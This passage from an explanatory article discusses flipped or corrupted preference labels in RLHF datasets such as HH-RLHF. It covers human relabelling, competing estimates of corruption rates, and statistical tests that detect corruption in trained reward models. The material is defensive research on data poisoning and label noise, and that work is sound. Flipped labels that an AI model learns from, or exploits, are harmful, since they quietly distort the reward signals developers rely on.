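Which labels get flagged as mistakes depends largely on the trusted set. When Min and colleagues replaced the concise answers in that set with long ones, the chance of ranking a flipped pair above an intact one fell to 20%, well below the 50% expected from guessing. They also retrained the model after reversing the most suspicious labels. Reversing 1.5 times as many labels as they had flipped raised accuracy on concise answers to 64%, compared with 59% for a model trained on the original labels, but lowered accuracy on long answers to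 38%, compared with the original model's 42%. At that point, the procedure was teaching the model to prefer short answers regardless of what the original annotators had preferred.

### Sending suspicious pairs back to people

Relabelling avoids relying on the detector to decide which labels are wrong. In *RLTHF*, Xu and colleagues combined it with the automatic reversals described earlier. They started with GPT-4o's labels and replaced more of the doubtful ones with human labels in each round, up to 6% to 7% of the total. Then they retrained the reward model on the human labels and the pairs where its preference clearly matched GPT-4o's label. They used the final reward model to choose the winner of every pair in the dataset and trained policies on those choices with DPO. The table shows how often each policy beat the starting model, as judged by Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

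| Labels used for DPO | HH-RLHF | Summaries (TL;DR) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with the same number of human labels placed at random | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| Relabelled with *RLTHF* | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Human labels only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

On HH-RLHF, targeted human labels added 8.9 points and random ones added 3.3, so choosing which examples humans label clearly mattered. The 2.4-point lead over fully human labels is less certain. If the comparisons were independent, it would take about 3,300 of them per policy to distinguish a gap of that size from chance.

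Xu and colleagues attribute that lead to cleaner data, because the human labels contain noise. But the human labels they added came from the same dataset, so nobody had judged the pairs again. Another explanation is that a single reward model labels similar pairs in similar ways. This consistency removes honest disagreement along with errors, and it may make the labels easier for a small policy to learn, whether or not they are closer to what people wanted.

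### How much of HH-RLHF is wrong?

Published estimates of the share of corrupted labels in HH-RLHF range from about 10% to 39%. The highest comes from Pan and colleagues, whose program flagged 39% of HH-RLHF. It also flagged 48% of SHP, the dataset of Reddit votes.

Checking single answers instead of pairs, as the program apparently did, can produce such figures even when every label is correct. Suppose two pairs are labeled correctly. In the first, an answer worth 9 out of 10 beats one worth 8, and in the second, an answer worth 3 beats one worth 2. A program that treats good answers as winners and bad ones as losers will flag half of these answers, the 8 because it is a good answer marked as a loser and the 3 because it is a bad answer marked as a winner. The 48% for SHP is close to what we would expect if one could tell almost nothing about whether an answer won by looking at it alone.

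The 39% figure also conflicts with how well models predict the labels. If random flips had reversed 39% of them, even a perfect model could agree with only 61%. Wu's smaller reward model agreed with about 66% of the test labels, so at most 34% could have been randomly flipped. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4o agreed with 74.7%, which would lower the limit to about 25%. However, their final reward model reached 91.8%, so their test pairs may have been unusually easy. Neither limit covers systematic errors, such as a consistent preference for longer responses, because a model can learn to predict those.

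Lower estimates have problems too. Yeh and Li write that deleting 20% to 30% of pairs worked best and that this matches the known amount of noise in HH-RLHF. But their scores for the four deletion rates show no clear peak, and the noise figure comes from the researchers who proposed reward-gap filtering. Using random samples, Min and colleagues estimated that 13% of labels were wrong in one case and 33% in the other, although the instructions were the same and the data were similar. That difference is too large to be due to chance, so these estimates depend heavily on which part of the dataset people examine.

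A reward model's disagreement with the labels is no better as a measure. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, had an independent reward model score the pairs in several public datasets. In UltraFeedback, HelpSteer and two others, it agreed with only 70% to 80% of the recorded preferences. If a reward model is right with probability a and a share s of the labels is flipped independently of its mistakes, the two agree with probability

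a(1 − s) + (1 − a)s

A reward model that agrees with 75% of the labels could be perfect with 25% of the labels flipped, right 85% of the time with 14% flipped, or right 75% of the time with none flipped. Djuhera and colleagues suggest that some of the disagreement comes from nearly identical answers.

These figures count labels that a program, a model or another person would have given differently. They don't measure corruption, which would require comparing each stored label with the annotator's choice. A developer who used 39% as the flip rate in robust DPO would greatly increase the variance of the loss to correct errors, most of which may not exist.

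### Testing the trained reward model

Even if a developer never checks the data, the reward model may show signs of corruption. Wu reports two statistical tests that detect this corruption and calls the failure to use such tests a "detection gap".

McNemar's test compares two models on the same test pairs. It ignores the pairs that both get right or both get wrong and counts the rest. If b is the number that only the clean model gets right and c is the number that only the suspect model gets right, the two should be about equal when the models are equally accurate. The test divides the difference by its expected chance variation:

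z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

A z above about 2 is unlikely to be due to chance. Wu's figures for DeBERTa with 10% of labels flipped imply that b was about 520 and c about 445, out of 8,552 test pairs. That gives a z of about 2.5, only just above 2, so repeats of the experiment would miss the difference fairly often. With 30% flipped, z is about 9. This agrees with Wu's report that the test reliably detected corruption from 20% upwards.

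McNemar's test is more sensitive than a simple comparison of accuracies because it excludes the pairs on which the models agree. But it can only detect that one model is more accurate than the other, not whether flipped labels caused the difference. Two models trained on the same clean labels with different random seeds can also differ in accuracy.

Training several models on each version of the data solves this problem. A two-sample test then checks whether the two groups' results could have come from the same distribution. Because margins shrink before accuracy falls, the groups can differ clearly even when their accuracies are close. Wu used this approach to detect every level of corruption, including 10%, with a p-value below 0.01.

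The number of models limits how strong such evidence can be. If the test treats each model as one observation, the most extreme result with five clean and five suspect models has a probability of 0.4%, because ten models can be divided into two groups of five in 252 ways. With three models on each side, as in Wu's Gemma runs, there are only 20 ways, so no result can have a probability below 5%.

Wu acknowledges that developers rarely have several models or a clean reference. Training more models only on the suspect labels wouldn't be enough, because they would all have the same shrunken margins and developers couldn't tell how large the margins should have been. Even a positive result wouldn't show which labels are wrong.

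When the original clicks were saved, a developer can usually learn more by comparing the stored labels with them. If 300 randomly chosen labels all match, probably fewer than 1% of labels changed after the click. This check takes an afternoon and requires no training runs. It misses faults that occur before the click, such as a page that links each answer's text to the other answer's ID. Questions with known answers are needed to find those faults.
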